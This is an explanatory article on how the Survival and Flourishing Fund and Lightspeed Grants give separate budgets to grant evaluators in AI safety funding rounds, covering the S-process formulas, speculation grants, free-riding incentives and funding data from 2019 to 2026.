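# Giving grant evaluators separate budgets in AI safety funding rounds

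## What are separate evaluator budgets, and who has used them?

With separate evaluator budgets, a donor recruits several people to assess applications and gives each a share of the money to direct, instead of asking them to agree on one list of grants. A formula then merges their choices into a single set of payments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been the main user of this design since 2019 in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. A second programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran one similar round in 2023.

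If a donor splits $1 million equally among four evaluators, each controls $250,000. One evaluator might think that a small research group with an odd idea is the best applicant, while the other three are unimpressed. The group still gets its money, because its one supporter can fund it without the others' approval. An evaluator in that position is called the project's champion.

On most panels the odd project would lose. Suppose five panel members score applications out of ten and the panel funds those with the highest averages. If the odd project gets one 10 and four 2s, it averages 3.6 and loses to a safe project with five 5s. The Long-Term Future Fund, a committee-run grantmaker in the same field, works in roughly this way. Its managers vote with numerical scores, and a grant goes through if the average is high enough. Where a panel lets any member block a grant, one objector can stop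 a project that the other four members strongly support.

Manifund, an online funding platform, gives individuals called regrantors budgets to spend on their own judgement, and no formula combines their choices. Two regrantors who like the same project have to find that out for themselves. Otherwise, both may pay for it, or each may hold back in the hope that the other will pay.

So the formula matters as much as the budgets. It has to handle overlap, either by having evaluators take turns or by refunding those who picked the same project. The word "budget" can mislead, because the money never belongs to the evaluator. The funder decides how much each evaluator directs and may ignore the result.

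### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. The money originally came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who has been SFF's main funder since. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at UC Berkeley, set up the fund with Tallinn's support and co-developed its method, the S-process.

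The S stands for "simulation". Each evaluator enters a value curve for every application they want to support, stating how much good each further dollar would do, and software calculates the resulting grants. The evaluators then meet to discuss topics chosen by approval voting, revise their curves and run the simulation again. Their inputs become final when the last meeting ends. Evaluators can therefore influence one another's opinions even though their budgets are separate, which matters for any claim that the design prevents groupthink.

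The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) wrote in its results for the second half of 2023 that the S-process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that excite everyone. It warned readers not to take the grants as the group's average opinion. Funders can also depart from the S-process's recommendations. In the same round, it recommended $223,000 from Tallinn for Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided independently to give the group $1 million, and the grant remained at that amount.

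The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has grown a great deal. SFF gives its totals from the last quarter of 2019 to 2024 in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the 2025 figure in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The total for the third quarter of 2019 is the sum of the six grants SFF lists for that quarter.

| Year | Total | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
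| 2019 | $2.9M | $0.9M in the third quarter and $2.0M in the fourth |
| 2020 | $5.4M | $1.8M and $3.6M |
| 2021 | $19.4M | $9.8M and $9.6M |
| 2022 | $18.1M | $8.1M and $10M |
| 2023 | $42.3M | $21M and $21.3M, the second including $9.6M from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0M | $19.9M in the general round, $4.1M in a round on secure AI hardware |
| 2025 | $34.9M | One |
| 2026 | $63.6M | Main Round only |

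That comes to roughly $200 million, excluding Lightspeed's share. Most of the money now goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts that year's AI funding at about $29 million and funding for biological risks, the second-largest area, at about $2.5 million.

SFF publishes an estimate of its giving before each round, and the estimates have tended to be low. It expected to give $10 million in the first half of 2023 and gave $21 million. For the general round of 2024, it expected to give $5–15 million and gave almost $20 million. One plausible reason is that funders can settle their final amounts after seeing what the evaluators found, so strong applications can lead them to give more.

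### Speculation grants

A full S-process round takes six to eight months, a long wait for a small organisation, so SFF also offers speculation grants, which can arrive as soon as a week after the request. One trusted person, a "Speculator", makes each grant from a personal balance. An early version of the programme had about $4 million. In its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, SFF cautioned that individuals had picked these grants, "instead of a committee", and that they might not match the fund's long-term vision. By February 2025, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 Speculators had some $20 million between them.

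Critch and Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, designed the system. Unlike in ordinary regranting, a Speculator's balance grows or shrinks according to how the next S-process round judges the grants. In SFF's example, Alice has a balance of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for an organisation, which leaves her with $150,000. At the end of the next round, the evaluators' value curves determine what those dollars were worth relative to the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round. Suppose they were worth $33,000. Tallinn also decides how much to spend on topping up balances, and SFF divides that sum among all the speculation grants in proportion to their value. If the sum is three times their total value, Alice gets back $99,000 and ends with $249,000. If Alice is also an evaluator in that round, SFF removes her own valuations before calculating her grant's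 value.

With a multiplier of three, Alice comes out ahead on any $50,000 grant that the evaluators value at more than about $16,700. With a multiplier of one, she could at best break even, and only if every dollar were as good as the best in the round. A growing balance therefore reflects Tallinn's enthusiasm for the programme as well as Alice's judgement, so it is fairer to judge Speculators by comparing their grants with those of other Speculators. Speculators also have an incentive to fund what the next set of evaluators will like. SFF leaves them free to back things that the S-process is unlikely to value, but doing so lowers their future balance.

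For the organisation, the quick grant works as an advance. If it has received $50,000 and the main round later recommends $80,000, it gets another $30,000. If the round recommends only $20,000, it keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

Speculators have also become gatekeepers. In its rules for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guarantees a place in a round only to applications that have won a speculation grant. An evaluator can add others by hand, but this is rare. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure leaves out applicants who found no Speculator willing to back them and went no further, so it doesn't show an applicant's chance of success. To be guaranteed a place, an application needs a grant from only one of about 40 Speculators.

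### Lightspeed Grants

In June 2023 Habryka launched Lightspeed Grants, a $5 million program run by Lightcone with Tallinn as its primary funder. He called it a kind of spinoff of SFF and a way to create more competition between methods of distributing money for Tallinn and other donors. Lightspeed and its funders chose about five people to evaluate applications, based on their general reasoning ability and on having networks that included applicants and their references. None of these evaluators served in SFF's rounds just before or after.

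Habryka gave practical reasons for Lightspeed at its launch. He said that applications to existing funders were needlessly complicated and that answers could take months. Donors played what he called "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another would fund an organisation first, while the organisation could not plan. Donors also had poor options. They could fund people they happened to know, start their own foundation, or give to something like the Long-Term Future Fund and learn little about where their money went. Lightspeed would let them read the applications, rely on its evaluators or bring their own, and change or withdraw their money after seeing the evaluations. Habryka did not mention groupthink or vetoes at the launch. The argument that separate budgets protect unusual projects comes more from SFF's account of its own design than from Lightspeed's.

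Lightspeed offered applicants a form that should take one to two hours and an answer within 60 days, or within 14 days if they asked for a "venture grant". Requests could run from $5,000 to $5 million. Individuals could apply without a charity behind them, whereas SFF's 2026 rules require them to have a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives the money on their behalf. "Venture grant" was Lightspeed's name for a speculation grant. For this first round, Lightspeed let SFF's Speculators spend their existing balances on its applicants, with the same promise that later evaluation would raise or lower those balances.

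The full round drew more than 200 applications, counting only applicants who also asked for a venture grant. In late July, Lightspeed told these applicants to expect final decisions around 14 August, about two weeks after its first target but within the 60 days. Habryka later judged that the team had kept to its timelines or overrun them slightly.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists 95 Lightspeed grants alongside its own results for the second half of 2023. They total $9.62 million, nearly twice the advertised budget. The smallest were $1,000 and the largest, to the alignment research group Orthogonal, was $493,000. Many went to single researchers. The listed grants add up to about $5.7 million in a first tranche and $3.9 million in a second. Of the 95 recipients, 27 received nothing in the first tranche. This fits Habryka's recollection that extra money arrived late and led the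 team to reverse some rejections.

The SFF and Lightspeed rounds ran at the same time, with similar applicants and the same main funder but different evaluators. They don't make a good natural experiment, though, because SFF waited for Lightspeed's amounts and factored them into its own round to avoid over-funding anyone who had applied to both. For instance, Orthogonal got nothing from the recommendations of SFF's own evaluators, but it already had $493,000 coming from Lightspeed, so this isn't evidence that SFF's evaluators thought less of it than Lightspeed's did.

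Lightspeed never ran a second round. Each of the five evaluators received $20,000, and the round took about eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it Habryka's. He has estimated that running such rounds again would cost about $500,000 a year. That is about 5% of roughly $10 million in grants, which seems modest, but Habryka says donors are much keener to fund projects than the work of coordinating donors. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, told Lightcone that it would pay only for work on the discussion site LessWrong, and soon stopped paying for that too. A lawsuit from the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX also made it an awkward time to hand out millions. Habryka has not dropped the idea. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen introduces a conversation about Habryka's plans for a better S-process platform.

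### The 2026 round

SFF has been adding evaluators and sorting them into groups. In 2024, it created two special tracks with their own evaluators (*S-Process Tracks*). The Freedom Track focuses on ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track focuses on ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. By 2025, these two tracks and the main track had twelve evaluators in total (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

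The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept that arrangement in its plan for 2026, with six evaluators and $10–20 million for the Main Track, and three evaluators and $2–4 million for each of the two special tracks. Applicants can flag their application for a special track, but evaluators in all three tracks may fund any eligible application. Evaluators must skim every application that won a speculation grant but can choose which ones to study closely, so a project's funding depends partly on whether an evaluator chooses to study it.

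SFF also added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each runs separately from the Main Round, with its own specialist evaluators and an expected $2–4 million. SFF chose the subjects partly to reach work that its earlier rounds had tended to miss. Altogether, it expected to give $20–40 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) puts the Main Round total at $63.64 million, against an estimate of $14–28 million for the three tracks. Much of the difference comes from a second donor. The round's announcement named only Tallinn as funder, but SFF's list of grants shows Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, alongside him on more than half of the awards. The listed grants total about $29 million from Moskovitz and $25 million from Tallinn, plus $9 million in matching pledges, which pay out only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. Excluding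 the pledges, Tallinn's share is near the upper end of the estimated range.

SFF expected to announce the theme rounds by the end of November 2026. In mid-November, its site had no results for them.

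## How do several budgets become one list of grants?

Tallinn begins an S-process round by choosing the evaluators. In 2021 he listed people he thought would do the job well, then narrowed the list using a few rules of thumb and some randomness, looking for varied views and a mix of newcomers and veterans. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who goes by his first name, was one of the six evaluators in that round and one of twelve in 2024. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi (2024) compares his experiences of the two rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its process often, so some details here apply to only one year.

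### Drawing the value curves

The evaluators declare their conflicts of interest when they first review the applications, and vote on them at the first meeting. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about an applicant but can't fund it. Other evaluators may give more to make up the difference, though not always in full. Zvi had to recuse himself from Lightcone in 2021 and believes this cost it a decent amount of money, because he would have funded it.

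Each evaluator then draws a value curve for each application. In 2021 a curve consisted of three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the point at which further dollars became useless, and the curvature of the line between them. By default the line was straight. If the first dollar is worth *v* and the last useful dollar is number *D*, then dollar number *d* is worth

*v* × (1 − *d*/*D*).

Only comparisons within one evaluator's curves matter. If an evaluator doubled every value, the grants would stay the same, so nobody has to decide whether one person's "10" means the same as another's. Zvi thought that honest estimates for different projects should often differ by factors of ten or a hundred, but in 2021 nobody entered numbers that far apart, so in practice the values worked more like a ranking. The curves also couldn't go below zero, so a project that an evaluator thought harmful looked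 the same as one they thought useless.

The 2021 list included an imaginary applicant called "hold", and money given to it went back to the funders for future rounds. Evaluators drew a curve for it as they did for any other applicant, so a project got an evaluator's money only while the evaluator thought the next dollar was better spent there than saved. According to Zvi, any one of the six evaluators would have returned a substantial part of the $9.6 million if they had controlled the whole amount. Together they found uses for nearly all of it, because each had favourites that the others didn't share.

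Evaluators discuss the applications after the first pass. The software shows where they disagree most, which helps them choose what to talk about, and it can chart how money flows from the funder through each evaluator to each project. In 2024 evaluators held three or four meetings of three hours each. They met only with others in their own track, so Zvi had just two people with whom to discuss well over 100 applications. By the last meeting, evaluators can see roughly which grants will result. In 2021 they spent most of their remaining effort on changes that would affect those grants.

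### Setting the budgets

Tallinn, as the funder, also draws a curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values the first dollar that evaluator directs and how quickly that value falls as the evaluator directs more. Together, these curves determine each evaluator's budget. He can change them during the round, so evaluators assess applications without knowing exactly how much money they will control. In 2021, Zvi advised evaluators to enter curves that would still make sense if the budgets changed.

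In that round, the evaluator who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least. The ratio was about three if money sent to "hold" is counted. Later rounds had wider gaps, at least between tracks. The 2024 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from the fund's announcement a year later. The last row shows a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves.

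| Group | 2024 estimate | 2024 total (average per evaluator) | 2025 estimate | 2025 total (average per evaluator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track, 6 evaluators | $3–10M | $11.8M ($2.0M) | $6–12M | $15.0M ($2.5M) |
| Fairness Track, 3 evaluators | $1–3M | $2.3M ($0.8M) | $2–4M | $1.8M ($0.6M) |
| Freedom Track, 3 evaluators | $1–3M | $3.3M ($1.1M) | $2–4M | $14.0M ($4.7M) |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | $1.7M | – | $3.6M |

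In 2025 SFF expected its two special tracks, Freedom and Fairness, to direct the same amount, but the average Freedom evaluator directed nearly eight times as much as the average Fairness evaluator. Tallinn's curves are the obvious explanation, although a group would also direct less if it found fewer projects worth funding. Either way, a track's advertised budget is a poor guide to how much its evaluators will direct.

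Two further steps can change the totals. Since 2025, applicants have been able to take some of their funding as a matching pledge. The algorithm raises the evaluations of those who do, to reflect the outside money the pledge should attract. Tallinn can then make final adjustments.

The curves can also be used to estimate how additional money would be distributed if someone offered it. After the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reran the simulation with an extra $5 million and with an extra $15 million, and published the results for other donors. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, would have received another $220,000 in the first case and another $1.21 million in the second. Tallinn's curves covered only the first $5 million, so SFF extended them by dividing the remaining $10 million among evaluators in proportion to his existing preferences.

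### Two rules for combining choices

According to Zvi, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) software cycles through the evaluators, and on each turn an evaluator gives $1,000 to the project they currently value most, taking into account what it has already received from anyone. This continues until the budgets run out. SFF gave the same outline in 2023, describing an algorithm "taking turns" on behalf of each evaluator in succession.

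A participant in an earlier round remembers a different version, in which the funder gives each $1,000 to the evaluator he currently values most, and that evaluator passes it to a project. The funder's curves would then determine the order in which evaluators take turns as well as the size of their budgets. That order can change which evaluator pays for a project that several of them like, as the example below shows.

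Lightspeed used a refund rule. The software first works out what each evaluator would fund with their budget if nobody else were taking part. When several evaluators fund the same dollar of a project's grant, they split the cost and get the rest back. If four evaluators each give $1,000 to one organisation, it receives $1,000 and each of them gets $750 back. They spend their refunds on whatever they would fund next, again ignoring the others. New overlaps produce new refunds, and the process repeats until the refunds are close to zero. Habryka's team settled on this version after trying many others.

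In a made-up example, evaluators A and B have $90,000 each. Every project can use at most $60,000, and every dollar up to that limit is equally valuable. A likes X best, then Y. B likes Z best, then X, then V.

Under the refund rule, A starts by giving $60,000 to X and $30,000 to Y. B gives $60,000 to Z and $30,000 to X. They have both paid for the same $30,000 of X, so each gets $15,000 back. A puts its refund into Y, and B puts its refund into X. A has already paid for that part of X too, so each gets another $7,500 back. The next refunds are $3,750, $1,875, and so on, and each evaluator's refunds add up to $30,000. In the end, X, Y and Z receive $60,000 each, and A and B have each paid half the cost of X.

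Under the turn-taking rule, A gives to X and B gives to Z, $1,000 at a time, until both projects are fully funded after 60 turns each. B would have been willing to help fund X, but A has already paid for all of it. A spends the remaining $30,000 on Y, and B spends the remaining $30,000 on V.

Under a rule that funds only what both evaluators support, X gets $60,000 and the other $120,000 stays unspent. A real committee would probably bargain, with A accepting Z in return for Y, but then its members would be backing projects they don't believe in.

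The table adds two cases in which an evaluator is less than honest.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | V | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, both honest | $60k | $60k | $60k | $0 | $0 |
| Refund, B hides interest in X | $60k | $30k | $60k | $30k | $0 |
| Turn-taking, both honest | $60k | $30k | $60k | $30k | $0 |
| Turn-taking, A pretends to prefer Y to X | $60k | $60k | $60k | $0 | $0 |
| Both must agree | $60k | $0 | $0 | $0 | $120k |

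Both formulas give Z its full $60,000, although only B wants it. They differ in who pays for X, which both evaluators like. The refund rule splits the cost between them, while the turn-taking rule charges whoever funds X first, usually the person who likes it most. If B could spend the whole $90,000 before A's first turn, B would pay for half of X, and the result would be the same as under the refund rule. So if the funder's trust does determine the order, an evaluator he trusts more may pay for more of the shared favourites.

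### Letting someone else pay

If B guesses that A will fund X anyway, B can enter a value of zero for X under the refund rule. There is then no overlap, so nobody gets a refund. X still receives its $60,000, all from A. B's third choice, V, gains $30,000, and A's second choice, Y, loses $30,000. This is the free-rider problem, as with public goods such as street lighting, where each neighbour wants the lamp but would rather let the others pay for it.

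Under the turn-taking rule, B has no need to do this, because A already pays for X when both are honest. But the rule gives A a reason to cheat. If A pretends to like Y more than X, A funds Y while B funds Z. Each then has $30,000 left, which pays for half of X. A gets X and Y in full instead of X and half of Y. A would gain nothing by doing this under the refund rule, because A and B split the cost of X however A ranks X and Y.

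But the trick depends on B being honest. If A delays and B has hidden any interest in X, X gets only $30,000, even though it is A's favourite and B's second choice. This is the "donor-chicken" that Habryka wanted Lightspeed to end, but among evaluators within a single round.

Zvi, an evaluator in 2021, found that several evaluators often agreed a project was worth funding and would have given it similar amounts. Whoever ranked it highest then paid, which left the others free to fund their next choices. By the last stage, they could all see how much money would move if they changed a number. He wrote that opportunities to be strategic were "abundant", and that he was most tempted when another evaluator was about to fund something he considered harmful.

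He decided to enter what he believed and trust the process, and he was confident that the others did the same. This is one participant's impression, however, and an evaluator who quietly lowered a number would have been hard to catch. Evaluators also had practical reasons to be honest, since Tallinn could cut the budget of anyone who seemed to be gaming the round and could decline to invite them back. These pressures should work better in a small group whose members expect to meet again than in a round with many strangers.

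It can also be hard to tell free-riding from a sensible division of labour. In 2024 Zvi gave much less weight to programmes that bring new people into the field, partly because he expected other evaluators to favour them. He admired METR's work but avoided giving it a large amount, because it could raise money elsewhere and he wanted to save his budget for projects that couldn't. The results fit his expectations. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures, MATS, which trains alignment researchers, got $639,000, all from the Main Track and none from Zvi's Freedom Track. METR got $166,000 from the Main Track and $2,000 from the Freedom Track.

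It is reasonable for evaluators to account for donors outside the round, because the formula has no other information about what those donors will do. Accounting for other evaluators in the same round is riskier. The turn-taking rule already prevents evaluators from paying twice for the same need, so marking a project down because others will fund it makes the same correction again. If all twelve evaluators had done this with MATS, it might have received very little.

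One remedy, which Zvi suggested in 2021, is to fund the consensus choices first. Before dividing the money, the software would fund any project that most evaluators would support if they each controlled all of it. In the example, the shared money would pay for X, leaving A and B with $60,000 each for Y and Z. No evaluator would have to worry about paying alone for a project that everybody likes. But B could still hide any interest in X, and with only A backing it, X would no longer count as a consensus choice. Zvi had also looked for formulas that gave weight to the number of people who support a project, and he concluded that all of them created bad strategic incentives.

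### Asking for more

Applicants could also exploit the 2021 formula by requesting more money, even if every evaluator was honest. With a straight-line curve, the value assigned to each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at the amount requested. The 500,000th dollar therefore looks half as good as the first if the applicant requests $1 million, but worthless if the applicant requests $500,000.

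Suppose an evaluator's budget runs out when the best remaining use of a dollar is worth half as much as the first dollar given to a project. If no one else has funded that project, it gets half of *D*, the amount beyond which more money would not be useful. If the evaluator sets *D* at the size of the request, an applicant who asks for $200,000 gets $100,000, and an equally good applicant who asks for $1 million gets $500,000. A different cut-off would change the fraction, but doubling the request would still double the grant.

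The same arithmetic penalised applicants with modest plans. Zvi gave the example of a charity that could use $200,000 and had no plans for more. If an evaluator entered $200,000 as the last useful dollar, the charity would get less than it needed. The evaluator could bend the curve so that it stayed high and then dropped sharply, but Zvi considered this a rather dishonest hack. The other option was to find some reason why $400,000 might be useful, such as not having to raise money the following year. The charity would then have a good chance of getting its $200,000, and quite possibly much more.

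In this analysis, published after the 2021 round, Zvi plainly advised applicants to ask for lots of money. When he returned in 2024, many applicants were requesting far more than they had ever spent. Some may have followed his advice, but he also found that nearly everyone wanted to expand, so it's hard to know how much of the increase was tactical.

By then SFF had changed the curves so that evaluators could build one from several straight segments instead of a single line from the first dollar to the last. In Zvi's example, an evaluator could give very high priority to the first $100,000 for an organisation called Acme and little or no value to anything beyond it. Under the old system, requesting $500,000 almost inevitably made Acme's first $100,000 easier to get, and the new curves removed that automatic link.

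They did not stop applicants from asking for too much, and evaluators still had to judge how much was reasonable. Zvi went through the applications once just for this purpose. He tried to reward modest requests, and he considered whether an applicant wanted full or partial funding, how long the money was meant to last, and whether the planned growth was faster than is usually wise. He guessed that asking for somewhat more still helped applicants on average, though much less than before, and he knew it had backfired with at least one evaluator. Such corrections take time, and with more than 100 applications, he read most of them only once.

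## Do separate budgets protect unusual projects from groupthink and vetoes?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its S-process generally favours what "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". This claim covers only how the formula uses evaluators' preferences. It leaves open whether evaluators form those preferences independently and whether the unusual projects they pick turn out well.

In July 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that opens a version of the S-process to other large donors. Lightcone Commons lists "plain bureaucratic conformity" among the traps that most philanthropists fail to avoid. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects that new donors left to themselves will make safe choices, miss weird or small opportunities, and give to regranting organisations that all make the same mistakes. He thinks the S-process can reduce these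 problems. Habryka says the latitude Tallinn gives evaluators has led to grants for everything from longevity research to a campaign for the legal rights of rivers.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that six evaluators judge a good but odd project independently, and each has a 30% chance of seeing its merit. All six miss it with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so at least one sees it about 88% of the time. A majority (at least four) see it only about 7% of the time, and all six see it less than 0.1% of the time.

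Vetoes can block most good projects even when each evaluator rarely objects. If each of six evaluators has an independent 20% chance of wrongly vetoing a good project, the project survives with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

The 30% figure is invented, but there is some reason to think novel projects divide reviewers. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that science agencies typically base decisions on a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that more novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. The paper offers this as one explanation for why critics find the agencies too conservative.

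The assumption of independence matters more. If the six evaluators always share one opinion, six budgets work like one, and the project has a 30% chance whether it needs one supporter or six. The table also includes a middle case, in which they share one opinion half the time and judge independently the other half. The last row uses the 20% chance of a wrong objection.

| Rule | Always independent | Shared opinion half the time | Always a shared opinion |
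|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 88% | 59% | 30% |
| Four of six must support it | 7% | 19% | 30% |
| All six must support it | Under 0.1% | 15% | 30% |
| Nobody may object | 26% | 53% | 80% |

So groupthink removes most of the one-supporter rule's advantage and makes the other rules work better. In the middle case, a good project is still about three times as likely to get one supporter as to get four.

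Evaluators also need time to notice a project's merit. According to Mowshowitz, evaluators in 2026 were supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. He has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time. If hurried reading cut each evaluator's chance of seeing a project's merit from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one of six independent evaluators would see it would fall from 88% to 47%.

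### How independent are the evaluators?

Zvi's account of the 2021 round suggests that the evaluators were far from independent. They had little time, so they relied on their existing impressions of people and organisations. They investigated only some of the applicants, and usually just one person did so, without spending many hours on it, so one mistaken impression could spread to everyone. Zvi didn't fund a proposal called PrivateARPA, which aimed to improve how science gets done. He had lost his notes on it, and he later worried that he had relied too much on the other evaluators' feelings about it.

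Most of the money that year went to organisations whose application titles had explicit effective-altruism branding, if Lightcone counts as one of them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. SFF has no formal connection to it, and Zvi doesn't belong to it, but he thought the other evaluators largely reasoned in its terms. Only one of them shared many of his doubts about it. This suggests groupthink but doesn't prove it, because the result also depends on who applied. Zvi found the pool of applicants weak, and he personally invited one outsider to apply, Emergent Ventures India, which makes grants to talented individuals.

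Some projects also lost their supporters because of discussion among the evaluators. Several organisations started the round with some evaluators looking to fund them and others who thought they were harmful. Many of those organisations ended up with no money. Nobody could block a grant, but the evaluators wanted to cooperate and took one another's worries seriously. Applicants had good reason to avoid upsetting anyone, since even a vague remark about their competence could do them a lot of harm.

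Objections didn't always stop a project from being funded. Zvi was sceptical about a large grant to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gives money to effective-altruism projects, but the answer to a question he asked about it in a meeting persuaded another evaluator to fund it. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war, faced objections about its size, its expertise and an error in its estimate of the risk of war. It still got as much as the most optimistic evaluator thought it could use, although Zvi believed the objections had probably cost it some funding.

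Experimental evidence suggests that criticism carries more weight than praise in these settings. Michael Roberto, a management professor, quotes two field experiments on real university grants. The experimenters recruited 369 evaluators from seven universities to assess 97 projects, with more than $250,000 at stake. They showed evaluators other reviewers' scores, varied whether those scores were higher or lower than the evaluator's own, and measured how evaluators changed their minds. Lower scores influenced evaluators more than higher scores that differed from their own by a similar amount. Evaluators who saw higher or similar scores wrote shorter comments and paid more attention to matters such as consistency with the other reviewers.

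If SFF's evaluators react in the same way, discussion will tend to do more harm than good to a project with one supporter. The software directs evaluators to their largest disagreements, which will probably include such a project. Suppose each supporter has an independent 50% chance of being talked out of their support. In the example above, the chance that the odd project keeps at least one supporter falls from 88% to 62%, which is still far higher than its chance of winning a majority. With separate budgets, a critic's low score can hurt the project only by influencing other evaluators, whereas under an averaging rule it also counts against the project directly.

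The evaluators also share a funder. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by a recent evaluator, describes the S-process as several evaluators competing to convince the funders to back their recommendations. Zvi found in 2021 that he had to weigh his own view of a project against what he expected Tallinn to think of it, since it was Tallinn's money. An evaluator can back an unusual project without the other evaluators' approval, but still needs to keep the funder's trust. Tallinn's preference for varied evaluators helps, as long as he remains willing to fund people he disagrees with.

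Splitting the evaluators into tracks probably helps too, because an objection that persuaded everyone in one track's meetings didn't automatically reach the other tracks. Lightcone Commons goes further by making meetings optional. But Habryka warns that funders will probably put less trust in an evaluator who never talks to anyone, and by default the platform lets all evaluators and funders see one another's priorities.

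### The veto that evaluators gave up

The 2021 round began with a rule that let any one evaluator veto the group's endorsement of a grant. If an evaluator disagreed with a grant, SFF would leave it off its public list, but the organisation would still get the money.

Zvi would have felt obliged to use his veto against one organisation, AI Objectives, whose agenda he thought harmful. He would also have vetoed two others if they had come closer to getting money. He thought that not using a veto would look like approval, so each evaluator would have had to either hide a grant from the public or appear to endorse it. Other evaluators had noticed the same problem, and all six agreed to give up the veto, which kept the public list of grants complete. Later rounds let evaluators mark their objections publicly instead.

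For extreme cases there was one other option, which Zvi called "the ultimatum". He believed someone would have used it if one particular organisation had been about to get money, and perhaps for one or two others. Nobody did, and he wondered whether it would have had any effect. The funders kept the power to stop a grant outright.

The AI Objectives Institute got its money in 2021. In 2024 it received another $538,000, none of it from Zvi's track. Lightcone Commons has kept the same principle. Its evaluators can "unilaterally recommend" any organisation in the world and cannot block one another's grants through the platform. Habryka reserves the right to refuse to handle a particular payment, but a funder can still send the money directly.

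### What the 2024 and 2025 results show

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes how much each track gave to each organisation, but not what each evaluator recommended. It also publishes a separate figure for the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves. The totals below group SFF's 2024 and 2025 recommendations by who paid for them. The last row overlaps with the others.

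| Source of the money | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 80 ($19.0M) | 88 ($34.3M) |
| One track only, with or without the Synthetic Mean | 54 ($9.9M) | 33 ($5.5M) |
| One track only, and nothing from the Synthetic Mean | 36 ($6.4M) | 30 ($4.5M) |
| Two or three tracks | 23 ($8.9M) | 55 ($28.9M) |
| Synthetic Mean alone | 3 ($0.2M) | 0 |
| At least 90% from one track | 47 ($12.7M) | 46 ($14.5M) |

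In 2024, about two-thirds of the recommendations, with half of the money, were each backed by only one track. In 2025, that fell to just over a third of the recommendations and 16% of the money. The drop is smaller when small contributions are set aside, because many organisations got a token amount from a second track in 2025. About half of that year's recommendations still drew at least 90% of their money from one track.

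These figures don't show whether a project had only one supporter. A track has three or six members, so a project funded by a single track may have had one supporter or as many as six. The members of a track that gave nothing didn't necessarily dislike the project, because under the turn-taking rule a track has little reason to add money once another has covered what the project needs. MATS, which is not an unpopular project, got all of its money from the Main Track in both years.

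The Fairness Track in 2024 provides better evidence. Its three evaluators directed $2.26 million, of which $2.10 million went to nine organisations that neither of the other tracks funded. Five of the nine were at universities, including Brown University's AI Governance Lab, which got $326,000, and the computer scientist Emma Pierson at Berkeley, who got $365,000. SFF lists no speculation grant for eight of the nine, so an evaluator probably added them to the round by hand, without going through the usual gatekeepers. Most of these grants would probably have failed a majority vote of all twelve evaluators across the three tracks.

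The 2025 round had larger gaps between tracks. The three Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million of the $34.33 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that evaluators crossed track boundaries substantially that year, which makes the split less meaningful. A project's track shows who chose it but gives little information about what it does. Applications that asked to be considered under the freedom theme received $11.8 million from all sources, so at least $2.2 million of the Freedom evaluators' money must have gone to applications that hadn't asked for this.

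For example, PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, got $12,000 from the Main Track and $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, got $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track. Neither received anything from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

The MIRI grant is weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were two of the six Main Track evaluators, and SFF's conflict rules would have prevented them from funding it. MIRI also has an unusual position but is well known, unlike an obscure project that evaluators would need to discover. PIBBSS is a clearer case of either two groups disagreeing or one leaving the other to provide the funding.

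Most of the money in both cases was also conditional. Matching pledges made up $994,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000 and $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. The organisation first had to raise a dollar from someone else for each dollar pledged. Three evaluators were enough to win a large recommendation, but full payment depended on other donors.

### Bringing back the average

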